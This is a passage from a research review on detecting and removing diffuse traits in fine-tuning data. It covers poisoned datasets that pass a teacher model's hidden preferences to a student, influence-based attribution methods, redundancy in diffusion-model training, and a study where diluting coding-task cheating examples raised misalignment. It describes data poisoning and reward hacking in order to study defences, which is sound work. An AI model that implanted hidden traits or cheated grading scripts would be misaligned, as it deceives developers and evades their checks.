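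Stricter filtering didn't measurably reduce distress either. A single pass by an LLM judge flagged 1,011 of 20,000 answers from Gemma 3 27B for negative emotion. Combining several passes nearly doubled the number of answers deleted, but the student's average distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, which is within the variation between runs.

Methods that score the effect of deleting a few examples are poorly suited to traits like these. As Google DeepMind points out, they suit behaviours that depend on a few specific examples. If any large part of the data is enough to produce a trait, deleting a few examples has almost no effect, so even a perfectly accurate influence score would be close to zero.

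### Finding a trait in data that looks clean

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked for hidden traits in Phantom Transfer, a set of poisoned datasets. A teacher model with a secret preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary prompts. A student model trained on those answers acquires the preference, even after filters have removed open references to its subject. Each poisoned answer is paired with a clean answer to the same prompt, so the researchers could test both deleting answers and replacing them.

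GradDiff, a gradient method, looks for the hidden trait without being told what it is. The detailed results here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, so they may contain errors. The four hidden preferences were for the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. GradDiff described the poisoned data in terms of British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. A similar method based on activations gave less clear descriptions.

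These themes suggest that the data is less clean than it looks. For example, British spelling connects an answer to the United Kingdom even if the answer never mentions the country. Conmy raises the same doubt about the Phantom Transfer filters, which may have left in associations such as rain and fish and chips.

Rosser and colleagues compared three methods for removing a known trait: an LLM judge; MAGIC, which computes influence by differentiating through the whole training run; and SwapMagic, their variant of MAGIC for replacing answers. The first column shows how often the student mentioned the preferred subject after the researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones. Without any replacement, the rate was 63%. For the second column, they started from clean data and replaced half of it with poisoned answers.

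| How the answers were chosen | 1% of poisoned data made clean | 50% of clean data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

If these figures are right, the trait is not spread evenly across the training data. Replacing a well-chosen 1% of the examples halved the mention rate, while replacing a random 1% barely changed it. Influence methods did much better here than on the OLMo habits, and clearly better than the judge.

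The second column also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to replace a random half of the poisoned answers with clean ones. Poisoning a random half of a clean dataset produces the same kind of mixture, and a student trained on that data never mentioned the subject. A developer who can get clean answers from another model might therefore not need attribution, though replacing half of a dataset costs more and could introduce the other model's faults.

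Rosser and colleagues, according to Barlark, describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, because the effect of a data change on this training run is unusually easy to estimate. Their methods were also slow and expensive, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. The results show that gradients can locate a diffuse trait under good conditions, but they do not yet show that a developer could use gradients on real fine-tuning data.

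### How much a single example matters

Evidence from image generators suggests that single examples lose influence as datasets grow. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) left each training image out of training in turn, kept the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change in each generated image.

Retraining a model for every omitted image would take far too much compute, so the researchers built generators that average the outputs of several smaller models. They trained a different combination of these models on each image, always using the same number of models. To remove an image's influence exactly, they switched off the models trained on it. Because the combinations were all different but equal in size, every other image still had at least one active model trained on it. With 20 models and ten per image, there are 184,756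 possible combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset they used.

They trained 24 such generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest possible change shrank steadily as the training set grew, including when they left out all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. One generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a landscape whose closest match in the training data was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Leaving out everything by Jones hardly changed the landscape.

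Some of this shrinkage is expected, because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To keep the share constant, Dai and Gifford split a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups and left out one whole group at a time. The effect still shrank with more data. The same shrinkage appeared when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 digits, so the unusual design isn't the cause.

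They suspect the cause is redundancy. In a large dataset, many examples teach the same feature, so the rest can make up for any one that is missing. Because redundancy comes from the data and not the type of model, they expect the same effect in other types of model. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the question as still open for large language models.

Redundancy in the training data could explain why filtering works in some cases and fails in others. Almost every document in OLMo's fine-tuning data shows an assistant answering a request, so no single document is essential for learning to act like an assistant. The 65 unsafe replies among more than 41,000 chats in the XSTest mixture had a large effect because few other examples taught the same behaviour. Dai and Gifford stress that their result concerns single images, people and artists, so it doesn't rule out finding a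 large group of examples that has an effect when removed together.

The effect of an example can also depend on what else is in the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, with prompts saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. They then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt until 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate rose to 16% with the grading-script prompt and stayed the same with the ordinary one.

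They attribute this to the contrast that the clean examples provide. When every example has the special prompt, nothing in the data teaches the model to connect the bad behaviour with that prompt. When the data also includes similar tasks without the prompt or the behaviour, the model learns to associate the two. An LLM judge that reads one example at a time can't detect this interaction. Influence scores could in principle reflect it, because they are computed on a model trained on the whole mixture, but a ranking of single examples would still not show that the harm comes from the combination.
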